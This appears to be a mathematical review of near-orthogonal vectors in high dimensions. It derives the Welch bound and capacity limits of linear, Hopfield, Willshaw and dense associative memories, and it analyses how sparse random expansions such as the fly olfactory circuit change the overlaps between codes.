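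Kainen and Kůrková describe a set of about 16.6 million vectors in 1,000 dimensions with overlaps of at most 0.2. Each vector has ten entries of +1 or −1 and zeros elsewhere. Vectors in this set with different nonzero positions have at most two of those positions in common, so their dot product is at most 2 and their overlap at most 2/10. Each set of positions is used with 12 sign patterns, whose dot products with one another are also at most 2.

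Luisto generated vectors by random sampling, by projecting orthogonal sets from higher dimensions, and by gradually pushing vectors apart. In the best set of 8,000 vectors in 1,024 dimensions, the largest overlap between any two vectors was 0.07. It would be about 0.18 in a purely random set of that size.

### Near-orthogonality to each vector but not to the group

A vector can be nearly orthogonal to every member of a collection and still lie close to a combination of them. If we draw 10,000 random vectors in 20,000 dimensions and then one more, v, the overlap between v and any one of them is typically about 0.007, and the largest of the 10,000 overlaps is about 0.03.

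The weighted sums of the stored vectors fill a subspace, called their span, which has 10,000 dimensions. We can rotate the whole space until this span lines up with the first 10,000 axes. Projecting v onto the span then keeps its first 10,000 coordinates and sets the others to 0. Each squared coordinate averages 1/d, so the projection has an average squared length of

n/d = 10,000/20,000 = 1/2.

The cosine of the angle between v and its projection is the length of the projection, √(1/2) or about 0.71, so v lies at about 45 degrees to the span. This angle varies little between draws, with a standard deviation of about 0.3 degrees. The example reflects a general theorem, cited by Gorban and colleagues, that in high dimensions almost every vector makes nearly the same angle with a given subspace, and the squared cosine of that angle is n/d. *The poison of dimensionality* (2024) gives a related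 bound for finite dimensions. With high probability, the overlap with even the best-matching direction in the span is at most a constant multiple of √(n ln(1+n)/d).

Cai and colleagues show that any two of the overlaps in a random collection are independent of each other. This does not make all of them independent together, so statistics on pairs of overlaps can miss dependence in the whole collection. Holm (2020), in *On the Distribution of Angles Between Increasingly Many Short Lattice Vectors*, proves that all the angles jointly behave like independent normal variables if the number of vectors, n, grows more slowly than d^(1/6), where d is the dimension. That condition allows very few vectors. Once n exceeds d, some of the vectors must be weighted sums of the others.

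Whether the group overlap does harm depends on which weighted sums a system forms. With n = d random vectors, every new vector is exactly a weighted sum of the stored ones, but Gorban and colleagues warn that the weights can be very large. If the weights must stay bounded, approximating an arbitrary vector can take exponentially many random vectors. A linear associative memory uses the overlaps themselves as weights, which are small, so the relevant total is S, the sum of their squares.

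### The Welch bound

In a random collection, each of the other n − 1 vectors contributes an average of 1/d to S, so S averages (n−1)/d. Choosing exactly orthogonal vectors reduces S to 0, but this is possible only when n is no larger than d. For larger collections, S has a lower bound that holds for any choice of vectors. Lloyd Welch published this bound in 1974, and *Geometry of the Welch Bounds* (2009) recounts that it was originally applied to designing signals for multichannel communications.

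The proof starts from the n × n table G of dot products between all the vectors, each of length 1. The eigenvalues of G are the factors by which it stretches space along its own principal directions. The proof needs four facts about them:

- They add up to n, because every diagonal entry of G is 1.
- None is negative.
- At most d of them differ from 0, because the vectors have only d dimensions to occupy.
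- Their squares add up to the sum of the squares of all the entries in G.

If at most d numbers add up to n, the sum of their squares is smallest when there are d of them and each equals n/d. That minimum is d × (n/d)² = n²/d, so

Σ (k_i · k_j)² ≥ n²/d, summed over all i and j.

The diagonal entries account for n of this total. Subtracting them and dividing by n gives the average for one vector:

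average S ≥ n/d − 1.

Unequal eigenvalues raise the total, so vectors that crowd into a few directions have a larger S than the dimension alone would suggest.

Dividing by n − 1 gives the mean squared overlap, which is at least (n−d)/(d(n−1)), the bound given in *Asymptotic Frame Theory for Analog Coding* (2021). The largest squared overlap is at least the mean, so the largest overlap is at least √((n−d)/(d(n−1))), the form given in *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026). For n = d + 1, this second bound equals 1/d, which agrees with Kainen and Kůrková's result that at most d vectors fit when the tolerance is below 1/d.

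The following values are for 1,000 dimensions. The column for the largest random overlap uses the estimate √(4 ln n / d).

| Vectors n | Average S, random | Lowest possible average S | Largest overlap, random | Lower bound on largest overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.14 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 0 | 0.17 | 0 |
| 2,000 | 2 | 1 | 0.17 | 0.022 |
| 10,000 | 10 | 9 | 0.19 | 0.030 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 999 | 0.24 | 0.032 |

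With 100 vectors, random codes are nearly as good as orthogonal ones. With 1,000, each random vector's squared overlaps with the others add up to about 1, the square of its overlap with itself, whereas orthogonal vectors would have no overlap. When n is greater than d, S for random codes exceeds the floor by 1 − 1/d, regardless of n. Careful design can therefore remove a large share of S when n is close to d, but only a small share when n is many times d.

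The 7 × 10¹⁰ random vectors that fit into 10,000 dimensions with overlaps below 0.1 have an average S of about seven million. A system can still tell them apart if it compares a cue with one stored vector at a time, because its accuracy then depends on the largest overlap. If it adds up the contributions of all the stored vectors, its accuracy depends on S, and d limits the number of vectors it can store far more severely.

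A set of vectors can have a low average S and still contain large overlaps. *Asymptotic Frame Theory for Analog Coding* notes that repeating a set of orthogonal axes several times also meets the Welch bound exactly, even though each vector has identical copies with an overlap of 1. The largest overlap can also shrink proportionally much more than the average S. Optimization reduced the largest overlap among Luisto's 8,000 vectors in 1,024 dimensions from about 0.18 to 0.07, but it could not have brought their average S below 6.8, compared with 7.8 for random vectors.

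## Capacity calculations for memories that store random patterns

When stored codes are random, we can calculate recall errors directly from their squared overlaps. We can then use these errors to calculate the memory's capacity, the number of memories it holds before recall fails by a stated criterion. Depending on the criterion and the readout, a network of 1,000 units can hold 36 patterns or 89,000, although the typical overlap between two patterns is about 0.03 in both cases.

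### Signal and interference in a linear memory

Suppose a linear associative memory stores n random keys of length 1, each paired with a value, and the values are orthogonal to one another and also have length 1. Querying the memory with one of the keys returns that key's value with strength 1, which is the signal, plus every other value with a strength equal to the overlap between its key and the query. Because the values are orthogonal, the squared length of the total unwanted part, called the interference energy, is the sum S of squared overlaps from the previous section, which averages (n−1)/d.

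In 1,000 dimensions the typical overlap is 0.032 however many pairs the memory holds, but the energy grows with every pair:

| Pairs n | Average interference energy | Cosine between answer and wanted value | Typical score of the strongest wrong value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.009 | 0.996 | 0.05 |
| 100 | 0.099 | 0.954 | 0.08 |
| 1,000 | 0.999 | 0.707 | 0.10 |

With 1,000 pairs, the interference is as long as the signal, and the answer points 45 degrees away from the correct value. This error is too large for a system that needs an accurate copy of the value, but a system that only has to identify the value can still do so easily. It computes the dot product of the answer with each candidate and chooses the candidate with the largest result. The correct value gives 1, while the strongest wrong one gives only about 0.1.

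*A Geometry-Based Capacity Theory for Finite-Feature Associative Memory* extends the energy calculation to memories that recode each key before storing it. The recoding uses R random features, which are sines and cosines of random projections of the key. The dot product of two recoded keys approximates a chosen measure of their similarity, K, and the interference energy is approximately

(n−1)/R + Σ K_ij², summed over every j other than i.

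The first term is noise from using a limited number of features, and it shrinks as R grows. The second comes from real similarity between the keys, and adding features does not remove it. If the second term is negligible, an average cosine of 0.95 requires about 9.3 features per stored item, and by the same formula 0.99 requires about 49. The theory assumes that the cue is an exact copy of a stored key.

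Orthogonal values need at least n output coordinates. If the values are instead random vectors in d dimensions, the matrix has only d² connections, and an interference energy of about n/d spreads over d directions. A single wrong value picks up about 1/d of that energy, so once n is much larger than d, its score has a standard deviation of about √n/d. The largest of n such scores is about √(2 ln n) standard deviations above 0, and it reaches the right value's score of 1 when

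d² = 2n ln n.

*Sharp Capacity Thresholds in Linear Associative Memory* proves that, for large d, this is the exact limit on how many pairs any matrix can store if every key must rank its own value first. For d = 1,000 the formula gives about 46,500 pairs. At that load, the simple product rule would have an interference energy of 46 and a cosine of only 0.15 between the answer and the wanted value.

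The product rule is certain to rank every value correctly only while d² exceeds 8n ln n, which allows about 13,200 pairs. It still works for most keys when the number of pairs is close to the higher limit. The factor of four is needed for the few keys whose signal happens to be weak. The proof handles these keys by reserving a small share of the coordinates for corrections, so that the rest of the matrix can follow the product rule.

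The logarithm comes from requiring the right value to score higher than every competitor. Without that requirement, n can grow in proportion to d². A formula in the same paper implies that a trained matrix can hold about 0.12d² pairs if, for nearly every key, the right value only has to score higher than the average of the top 1% of its competitors.

*Factual recall in linear associative memories* (2026) obtains the n ln n scaling by a counting argument. It simplifies the problem by giving each key its own independent set of n candidate values. An arbitrary matrix then ranks the right value first for one key with probability 1/n, and for all n keys with probability (1/n)ⁿ, or exp(−n ln n). The d² entries of a matrix can be chosen to rank the right value first for every key only while n ln n is at most of order d².

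### Adding many vectors into one

Hyperdimensional computing, which Kanerva described in 2009, represents a set of items by the sum of their vectors. Suppose we add m random d-dimensional vectors with entries of +1 and −1. To test whether an item is in the set, we take the dot product of its vector with the sum and divide by d. The result averages 1 for a member and 0 for any other item. In both cases the noise has variance of about m/d, for the same reason as in the linear memory.

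With a threshold of 0.5, the chance of a wrong decision about one item is the chance that a normal variable exceeds its mean by more than 0.5√(d/m) standard deviations, where d is the number of dimensions and m is the number of vectors in the sum. In 10,000 dimensions, this is about 3 in 10 million for a sum of 100 vectors and 1.3% for a sum of 500.

To read the whole set back, we must test every item in the vocabulary. We can then safely add about d/(8 ln N) vectors, where N is the vocabulary size. In 10,000 dimensions, this is about 180 vectors for a vocabulary of 1,000 items, with roughly a 10% chance of any mistake, and about 90 for a vocabulary of a million. So although the space can hold 70 billion vectors with overlaps below 0.1, a sum can safely contain only one or two hundred of them.

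Many systems keep only the sign of each coordinate of the sum, so that the result is again a vector of +1 and −1. This reduces the number of items it can store by a factor of 2/π, to about 64% of the original number. Multiplying each key by its value, coordinate by coordinate, lets a sum store key-value pairs instead of single items. Multiplying the sum by a key then recovers its value, with the same noise from the other pairs as from other single items.

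### The Hopfield network

Hopfield (1982), in *Neural networks and physical systems with emergent collective computational abilities*, described a memory in which every unit connects to every other and the output becomes the next input. Each pattern acts as both key and value, so the network can complete a partial or damaged cue. With units of +1 and −1, the connection between units i and j has the strength

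w_ij = (1/d) Σ ξ_i ξ_j, summed over the n stored patterns,

where ξ_i is the entry of a pattern at unit i. The units take turns, in random order, to adopt the sign of their total input. Because the connections are symmetric, each change lowers a quantity that Hopfield called the energy (unrelated to interference energy), and the network must eventually settle.

To see whether a stored pattern is stable, we start the network in that pattern and look at the input to one unit. Multiplied by the unit's correct sign, the input is

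1 + Σ (random sign) × (overlap of another pattern with this one).

Hopfield used the term "pseudoorthogonality" for the fact that the noise from the other stored patterns averages 0. With n patterns and d units, the variance of this noise is about n/d. The unit flips to the wrong sign if the noise falls below −1, which is √(d/n) standard deviations below its mean. For 100 patterns in 1,000 units, this is 3.2 standard deviations, and about 8 bits in 10,000 go wrong at the first step.

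The wrong bits then become part of the next input. They disturb the cancellation between patterns and make the noise larger, which can cause more wrong bits. Amit, Gutfreund and Sompolinsky (1985), in *Storing Infinite Numbers of Patterns in a Spin-Glass Model of Neural Networks*, calculated where this process ends. If m is the overlap between the final state and the stored pattern, and α = n/d is the load, then for a large network

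m = erf(m / √(2rα)).

The function erf(x) gives the share of a normal distribution that lies within √2 × x standard deviations of its mean. The factor by which feedback multiplies the noise variance is r, which has its own equation. As the load rises to 0.138, r reaches about 1.5 and m falls to 0.967, so about 1.5% of the bits are wrong. Above 0.138, the only solution is m = 0, and the network loses all its memories at once. The calculation used the replica method, a non-rigorous technique from the physics of disordered magnets. Mathematicians have since proved that capacity is proportional to d, though with smaller constants.

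Errors fall quickly below the limit. At a load of 0.05, only about 4 bits in a million are wrong. Perfect recall is still a much stricter requirement, because a large network has many bits that could go wrong. The chance of an error in one bit is roughly exp(−d/(2n)). For a typical pattern to have no errors, this must be below 1/d, which gives

n < d/(2 ln d).

If all n patterns must be recalled perfectly, all nd bits must be correct. The chance of an error in any one bit must then be below about 1/d², and n can be at most d/(4 ln d). *The capacity of the Hopfield associative memory* (1987) proves this limit and the limit of d/(2 ln d) when only most of the patterns must be perfect. For 1,000 units, the limits are 36 and 72 patterns, compared with 138 when 1.5% of the bits may be wrong.

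Hopfield's simulations had reached a similar figure, about 0.15d. In a network of 100 units, recall of five patterns was almost always exact. With 15 patterns, about half led to stable states with fewer than five errors, and the rest ended far from where they started. But Hopfield's units took the values 0 and 1, which doubles the noise variance relative to the squared signal, so the agreement with 0.138 is less close than it looks. Reducing every connection to +1 or −1 cut the capacity of Hopfield's network to 2/π of its original value, as taking signs does for a sum of vectors.

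Hopfield gave two reasons for using random patterns. The first is that random patterns represent our ignorance of what a brain stores. The second is that a nervous system that recoded its signals for efficient storage would produce codes that look random. This second reason is a hypothesis about the brain, and the capacity calculation gives no evidence for it.

For exactly orthogonal patterns, the limit is d rather than 0.138d, according to *Energy-Based Dynamical Models for Neurocomputation, Learning, and Optimization* (2026). The small overlaps between random patterns therefore reduce a Hopfield network's capacity by about six-sevenths. However, the higher limit overstates the advantage of orthogonal patterns. If a network stores d of them and each unit is also connected to itself, the connections form the identity matrix, so every state is stable and the network cannot correct errors.

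### Sparse patterns

Hopfield's storage rule fails badly when most units are inactive in every pattern. Such patterns have a negative mean entry a, and their overlaps average a² instead of 0, so the interference no longer cancels. *Information storage in neural networks with low levels of activity* shows that the network can retrieve fewer than 1 + 1/a² of these patterns. If 5% of the units are active, a is −0.9 and the limit is two patterns, regardless of the network's size. Subtracting the mean from each pattern before storing it, as in the centred codes described earlier, restores the capacity.

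Centring also allows sparse patterns to outnumber dense ones. Suppose the patterns consist of 0s and 1s with activity fraction f, and each connection stores the sum of (ξ_i − f)(ξ_j − f) over all patterns. If we present one of the patterns, the input to unit i, suitably scaled, is

(ξ_i − f) + Σ (ξ′_i − f) × c,

where ξ′_i is the entry of another pattern at that unit and c is that pattern's centred overlap with the cue. Units that should be active receive 1 − f and units that should be silent receive −f, a difference of 1. The centred overlap has variance 1/d at any activity fraction, and ξ′_i − f has variance f(1−f), so the noise variance is about nf/d.

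Silent units far outnumber active ones, so the chance that a silent unit fires by mistake must be well below f. If the threshold lies just below the level of the active units, this chance is roughly exp(−d/(2nf)). Setting it equal to f gives

n ≈ d/(2f|ln f|).

Tsodyks and Feigelman obtained this scaling in 1988. For d = 1,000 and f = 0.01, the formula gives about 10,900 patterns, 79 times as many as the Hopfield network can store. This number is rough because the formula describes the limit of large networks and these patterns have only ten active units each. An activity fraction of 1% is realistic for the human medial temporal lobe, which contains the hippocampus, according to an estimate cited in *Storage capacity of networks with discrete synapses and sparsely encoded memories* (2021).

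The gain from sparse codes comes from the factor f(1−f), which reduces the noise. Another memory disturbs a unit mainly when that unit is active in the memory, and at f = 0.01 any given unit is active in only one memory in a hundred. Sparse codes are not closer to orthogonal, since their centred overlap c is just as large as that of dense codes.

A theorem by Baldi and Vershynin (2021), in *A Theory of Capacity and Sparse Neural Encoding*, supports this explanation, because it applies to dense keys with sparse values. For the best possible layer of threshold units with d inputs, storing n pairs is possible up to

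2nf ln(n/d) = d,

where f is the activity fraction of the values alone. The layer can store 10d pairs if about 2% of the output units are active in each value. The keys overlap as much as any other random vectors, so the extra capacity must come from the values. For real neurons with graded firing rates, Treves and Rolls (1991) also found that the sparseness of the code is the crucial parameter for the number of patterns.

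However, each sparse pattern contains less information. A dense pattern of 1,000 units can hold 1,000 bits, whereas a pattern with exactly 10 of 1,000 units active holds only 78. In the example above, the number of patterns rises 79-fold, but the total information rises only about sixfold, from 138,000 to 850,000 bits. As f shrinks further, the total approaches d²/(2 ln 2), or 0.72 bits for each of the d² connections. Near this limit, making the patterns sparser increases the number stored but barely changes the total information. For this reason, Dubreuil, Amit and Brunel calculate capacity both in patterns and in bits per synapse.

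### The Willshaw memory

Willshaw, Buneman and Longuet-Higgins (1969), in *Non-Holographic Associative Memory*, had already proposed a simpler memory for sparse patterns, as an improvement on models based on holograms. Each connection is off or on. Storing a pair of patterns switches on every connection between an active input unit and an active output unit, and a connection that is already on stays on. In recall, an output unit fires only if its connections from all the active inputs are on.

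The correct units always fire, so the only errors are extra active units. Suppose the memory has d input and d output units, and each code has k = fd active units. Each stored pair turns on a fraction f² of the connections, so after n pairs the fraction still off is about exp(−nf²). The memory works best when half the connections are on, which happens at n = 0.69/f². An incorrect unit then fires with probability (1/2)^k. With k = log₂ d, about one extra unit fires per recall.

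For d = 1,000 and k = 10, this gives 6,900 pairs. Multiplying the number of pairs by the information in each value gives the total. For large d, a value with k active units carries about k log₂ d bits, so the memory holds

(0.69d²/k²) × k log₂ d = 0.69d² bits

when k = log₂ d. The exact constant is ln 2, so no more than 0.69 bits fit into each one-bit connection. The example has a little over half a bit per connection, because a choice of 10 units out of 1,000 carries 78 bits and not the 100 in the approximation. Palm (1980), in *On associative memory*, calculated that more than 688,000 bits fit into a matrix of 1,000 by 1,000 one-bit elements, which is almost at the limit.

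This memory needs codes in which only a very small fraction of the units are active. If half the units were active in each code, a single pair would switch on a quarter of all the connections, and ten pairs would switch on 94% of them.

### Dense associative memories

In a Hopfield network, each stored pattern influences the next state in proportion to its overlap with the current one. Krotov and Hopfield proposed a steeper rule in 2016, in which each pattern's influence is proportional to a higher power of the overlap or to an exponential function of it. They called this a dense associative memory, though "dense" does not refer to the activity of the codes.

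Squaring is the simplest change. A cue that matches its pattern exactly still has an influence of 1, but an overlap of 0.03 now has an influence of only 0.0009. In general, if the influence is the overlap raised to the power q, the noise from n patterns has a variance of

n × (2q−1)!! / d^q,

where (2q−1)!! is the product of the odd numbers up to 2q−1. The factor is 1 for the Hopfield network (q = 1) and 3 for squared overlaps (q = 2). The number of patterns can therefore grow as d^q without increasing the noise. With squared overlaps, about 1% of the bits go wrong at the first step when n is 0.06d², or 60,000 patterns in 1,000 units.

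Gaikwad (2026), in *Algorithmic Analysis of Dense Associative Memory*, tested the squared rule in networks of realistic size. Each recall started from a cue with 15% of its bits wrong and counted as successful if at least 95% of the units matched the stored pattern. At a 95% success rate, 100 units held 450 patterns and 500 units held 16,915, compared with Hopfield limits of 14 and 69. The load at 500 units was 0.068d² and still rising with network size towards a theoretical limit of 0.089d², which applies to almost perfect cues and tolerates more errors in recall.

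The steep rule weakens the signal from a damaged cue as well as the noise. A cue with 15% of its bits wrong has an overlap of 0.7 with its pattern, and squaring reduces this to 0.49. With 40% wrong, the overlap of 0.2 becomes 0.04. In Gaikwad's tests, half the recalls failed when 40% of the bits were wrong at a load of 0.005d², and when 35% were wrong at 0.02d². Larger networks tolerated more damage at the same load. With 38% of the bits wrong and a load of 0.005d², the success rate rose from 53% in a network of 200 units to 100% in one of 600.

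An exponential rule raises the limit to about 2^(d/2) patterns, or 10¹⁵ for a network of only 100 units. Near-orthogonality cannot explain this number, because with so many random patterns, each has a nearest neighbour that typically agrees with it in about 89% of its bits, an overlap of 0.78. The exponential is steep enough for an overlap of 1 to outweigh one of 0.78, but the cue must be almost perfect. A cue with 6% of its bits wrong may be closer to the neighbour than to the right pattern.

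These memories also need more connections or more units. The squared rule needs a connection for every set of three units instead of every pair. *A Biologically Plausible Dense Associative Memory with Exponential Capacity* (2026) points out that such interactions are hard to build from biological synapses. The alternative is to add hidden units that connect to the others through ordinary synapses. The simplest version has one hidden unit for each pattern, so the number of units grows with the number of memories. The same paper presents a network whose capacity grows exponentially with the number of hidden units. This network has far too few connections to specify that many independent random patterns, so the stored memories must share some structure.

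### Dimension, sparseness and readout compared

The table applies the formulas to random codes with 1,000 coordinates. They are limits for large d, so the numbers are approximate.

| Memory | Criterion | Memories at d = 1,000 | Growth with d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, orthogonal values | Average cosine of 0.95 | 109 | d |
| Linear, random values, product rule | Right value ranks first for every key | 13,200 | d²/ln d |
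| Linear, random values, best matrix | Right value ranks first for every key | 46,500 | d²/ln d |
| Hopfield | Every pattern exact | 36 | d/ln d |
| Hopfield | About 1.5% of bits wrong | 138 | d |
| Centred on–off codes, f = 0.01 | Few false activations | 10,900 | d, for fixed f |
| Willshaw, f = 0.01 | About one extra active unit | 6,900 | d²/(ln d)², if k = log₂ d |
| Dense, squared overlaps | State stays close to the pattern | 89,000 | d² |
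| Dense, exponential | Almost perfect cue | 10¹⁵⁰ | 2^(d/2) |

Capacity depends on dimension in every row because the typical overlap is 1/√d. Doubling d doubles the capacity of a Hopfield network and quadruples that of a memory with squared overlaps. At a fixed dimension, reducing the activity fraction to 0.01 multiplies the Hopfield capacity by 79, and squaring the overlaps without changing the patterns multiplies it by about 640. The linear memory holds over a hundred times as many pairs when the readout picks the best match as when it must reproduce the value accurately, though the values are random in the first case and orthogonal in the second.

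Adding dimensions also adds connections, however. A Hopfield network with twice as many units has four times as many connections, so it holds half as many patterns per connection. The memories in the table differ much less in bits per connection than in the number of patterns they store. The best linear memory picks one of 46,500 values for each key, which takes 15.5 bits, for a total of 0.72 bits per connection. The Hopfield network stores about 0.28 bits for each distinct connection, the Willshaw memory about 0.5, and the memory with squared overlaps also about 0.5, spread over 166 million three-way connections. For random patterns, then, sparse codes increase the number of stored patterns mostly by putting less information in each one, while a steep readout does so mostly by using more connections.

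## What a sparse random expansion does to the overlap of two inputs

The capacity formulas assume random codes, but the inputs to a real memory often resemble one another. A common proposal is that a circuit can make its own random codes by sending each input through random connections to a much larger set of units and letting only the most strongly driven units fire. Inputs that are already similar still do not get nearly orthogonal codes, contrary to the strongest version of this proposal, and a single curve shows how far from orthogonal their codes are.

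### The output-overlap curve

The input x is a vector of length 1 in d dimensions. It feeds m units, whose weights are drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. A unit's total input is the dot product of its weights with x. Under a rule known as winner-take-all, the fraction f of units with the strongest total input fire (output 1), and the rest stay silent (output 0). When m is large, this amounts to each unit firing if its total input exceeds a fixed threshold θ, which a standard normal variable exceeds with probability f. For f = 0.05, θ is 1.645.

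Now present a second input y, whose overlap with x is ρ. The totals that a unit receives from x and from y are both standard normal variables. Because the weights are independent, the correlation between the totals is the sum of the products x_i y_i, which is ρ. Each code has fm active units, so the expected overlap of the two codes is

C(ρ) = P(both totals exceed θ) / f.

The overlap is the chance that a unit fires for y, given that it fires for x. If each unit fires with probability f, the overlap for unrelated inputs is f²/f = f, the average for random on–off codes. *Exact Limits of Random Projections for Preserving Geometry* (2026) derives the same baseline by a different route. As the correlation between two lists of q scores vanishes, the expected share of their top k entries in common tends to k/q.

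Numerical integration gives the rest of the curve:

| Input overlap ρ | f = 0.5 | f = 0.05 | f = 0.01 | f = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.13 | 0.05 |
| 0.9 | 0.86 | 0.64 | 0.54 | 0.44 |
| 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.81 |

When 5% of units fire (f = 0.05), two inputs 60 degrees apart get codes about 76 degrees apart, which many people would accept as nearly orthogonal. Two inputs 26 degrees apart (an overlap of 0.9) get codes only 50 degrees apart. Even when one unit in a thousand fires, the codes for inputs with an overlap of 0.9 share 44% of their active units.

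The curve can also be written as a power series. Juny Pina, Greatorex and Chicca (2026), in *Online gas classification at the edge*, use it to analyse an electronic nose modelled on the insect brain. With φ(θ) for the height of the bell curve at the threshold and He for the Hermite polynomials, a standard family, it is

C(ρ) = f + (1/f) Σ (ρʲ/j!) [φ(θ) He_{j−1}(θ)]², summed over j = 1, 2, 3, …

(The published version divides the sum by f², which would give two identical inputs an overlap above 1.) Every coefficient is a square, so none is negative. The curve therefore rises and gets steeper as ρ goes from 0 to 1.

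The curve rises with ρ, so more similar inputs get more similar codes on average. It also steepens, so it lies below the straight line from f to 1, on which the centred overlap of the codes (measured from the average activity, as before) would equal ρ. The centred overlap of the codes is therefore smaller than the overlap of the inputs for all f and ρ strictly between 0 and 1. At f = 0.05, an input overlap of 0.5 becomes a centred overlap of 0.20, and 0.9 becomes 0.62.

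### Adding units and raising the threshold

The average code overlap C(ρ) does not depend on the number of units m, which affects only how much the overlap varies around that average from one set of random weights to another. For ρ = 0.5 and f = 0.05, the overlap is 0.24 ± 0.04 with 2,000 units and 0.24 ± 0.004 with 200,000. Raising the threshold so that 1% of the units fire instead of 5% lowers the average to 0.13.

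This is consistent with a theorem in *Enhancing Adversarial Defense by k-Winners-Take-All* (2019), which shows that if the number of winners stays fixed while the layer grows, the sets of active units for different inputs eventually have no members in common. The codes separate because f falls as the layer grows. For similar inputs, the overlap falls slowly. In the table, lowering f from 0.05 to 0.001 reduces the overlap of the codes only from 0.64 to 0.44 when ρ = 0.9.

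In this model of random connections, expansion still helps indirectly by allowing sparser activity, which lowers the overlap. A code needs enough active units to drive whatever reads it, and 100 active units at f = 0.001 require a layer of 100,000. *Sparse synaptic connectivity is required for decorrelation and pattern separation* describes Marr–Albus theory as attributing pattern separation to both sparser activity and expansion.

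The derivation assumes that each unit's total input is normally distributed. This holds when the weights are normally distributed, but it can fail when each unit sums only a few inputs. Juny Pina and colleagues connected sensor readings to 10,000 units through random on–off connections. With only eight sensor channels, pairs of inputs with the same overlap produced codes whose overlaps varied widely around the theoretical value. The spread narrowed when they added differences and ratios of the channels to the input, although these carry no new information. In one comparison, expanding the input from 24 to 136 features in this way raised a trained classifier's accuracy on gas mixtures from 72% to 79% when it was given the sparse code, but lowered it from 62% to 50% when it was given the features directly.

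A component shared across inputs also makes the codes of unrelated inputs overlap too much. Two unrelated on–off inputs with half their coordinates active have an overlap of 0.5, so at f = 0.05 their codes overlap by 0.24 instead of 0.05. Centring the inputs removes the excess, as does setting each unit's threshold so that every unit fires for the same share of inputs. In *On Design Choices in Similarity-Preserving Sparse Randomized Embeddings*, Kleyko and Rachkovskij (2025) tested several ways of preparing data for on–off codes. Centring followed by scaling to equal length preserved similarity best on all three of their data sets. On word vectors, they also got much better results by giving every unit exactly the same number of input connections, probably because the units with the most connections otherwise win for almost every input when all inputs are positive.

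### Pulling codes apart

Kanerva's sparse distributed memory, published in 1988, is a random expansion with a very high threshold. It has a fixed set of storage locations, which *Prevalence and recoverability of syntactic parameters in sparse distributed memories* (2015) describes as randomly distributed through a high-dimensional space. To store an item, the memory adds it to every location whose address differs from the item's address by no more than a set number of bits. To recall an item, it adds up the contents of the locations within the same distance of the cue. Each location acts as a random unit with a threshold, and the set of active locations is the expanded code.

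With 1,000-bit addresses and a limit of 451 mismatches, each address activates about one location in a thousand, so the last column of the table applies. Two addresses that differ in 250 bits have an overlap of 0.5 and share about 5% of their active locations. An item stored at one therefore contributes to recall at the other at about 5% of its full strength. *Beyond LLMs, Sparse Distributed Memory, and Neuromorphics* credits Kanerva with using near-orthogonality to avoid interference, and interference between unrelated addresses is indeed only about 0.1%.

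The same memory must also recall an item from a damaged cue. A cue with 50 wrong bits has an overlap of 0.9 with the right address and still reaches 44% of the right locations, so recall succeeds. If the expansion made the codes of any two different addresses orthogonal, a single wrong bit would prevent recall. *Attention Approximates Sparse Distributed Memory* (2021) shows that, for nearby addresses, the number of shared locations falls roughly exponentially with distance. Attention, the step by which language models look up earlier words, also weights stored items by an exponential function of similarity.

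Marr–Albus theory also emphasizes separation. *The self-organized learning of noisy environmental stimuli requires distinct phases of plasticity* (Krüppel and Tetzlaff, 2020) summarizes the theory as claiming that expansion and sparse activity turn overlapping patterns into nonoverlapping ones. For random connections, "less overlapping" would be more accurate.

The fruit fly's sense of smell fits the model closely. *A neural algorithm for a fundamental computing problem* (Dasgupta, Stevens and Navlakha, 2017) describes how 50 types of input neuron project to 2,000 Kenyon cells, each of which sums about six randomly selected inputs. A single inhibitory neuron then silences all but the most active 5%, leaving about 100 active cells for each odour. By the formula, two unrelated odours should share about five of them.

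In the supplement to that paper, Dasgupta and colleagues explain why low overlap helps learning. Most of the 50 input types respond to most odours. If the fly learned by directly changing the connections from those inputs, learning about one odour would change connections that most other odours also activate.

### Keeping the order of similarities

Dasgupta and colleagues mainly argue that similar odours should get similar codes, because a fly that has learned to avoid an odour should also avoid a slightly different version of it. They point out that the fly's circuit resembles locality-sensitive hashing, a method computer scientists use to search large databases. The method gives each item a short tag so that similar items tend to get similar tags.

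They tested the idea on 10,000 items from each of three collections, two of images and one of word vectors. For 1,000 of the items, they found the 200 nearest neighbours from the full data and compared this ranking with the one based on the tags. With four active units per tag and a layer ten times as wide as the input, the fly's method had an average precision of 44.8% on a collection of handwritten digits, against 16.0% for conventional hashing, though a layer that wide also needs far more computation. On another image collection, tags made of the four most active units scored 32.4%, compared with 17.7% when the four units were fixed in advance.

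Their proof covers only the random connections, which preserve distances between inputs on average. For normally distributed weights, the output-overlap curve extends the result to the winner-take-all step, because the curve rises and so preserves the order of similarities. The order is reliable only if the scatter is small. At f = 0.05, raising the input overlap from 0.5 to 0.55 raises the code overlap by about 0.03. That is less than the scatter of 0.04 with 2,000 units, but far more than the scatter with 200,000. As expected, Kleyko and Rachkovskij found in data that, with 5% of the units active, the ranking of neighbours generally improved as the layer grew, which they attribute to more accurate estimates of similarity.

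So adding units doesn't lower the overlap, but it does help preserve its order. This is one reason to think of a large random layer as a tool for measuring similarity. Dasgupta and Tosh (2020) develop this view mathematically in *Expressivity of expand-and-sparsify representations*. Each unit responds only to inputs in a region around its own weight vector. They prove that a weighted sum of the units can approximate any continuous function of the input as closely as desired if the layer is large enough. The weight for each unit can be the average value of the function over the inputs that make it fire.

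The required size of the expansion grows very fast with the dimension of the input. Random weights also waste units when the data occupy only a small part of the space. In one of Dasgupta and Tosh's examples, the inputs lie on a circle within a d-dimensional sphere and only one unit fires for each input. Only about m^(1/(d−1)) of the m units ever fire, so in ten dimensions only a handful of a million units would be useful. Giving each unit its own threshold fixes this, because every unit then fires for the same share of the inputs, and the error depends on the dimension of the data instead of d. Drawing the weights from roughly the same distribution as the inputs also gives much better guarantees.

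Sinha and Tosh, in *Optimal rates for density and mode estimation with expand-and-sparsify representations*, show that a simple linear function of the sparse code can estimate how common inputs are near a given point, with errors that shrink at the best possible rate. Juny Pina and colleagues used a cruder version in their gas classifier. A single output unit strengthened its connections from the active units, and its response to each gas rose steadily with the number of times that gas had appeared, until it saturated. Each exposure gave somewhat different sensor readings, so the count depended on the active units that exposures to the same gas shared.

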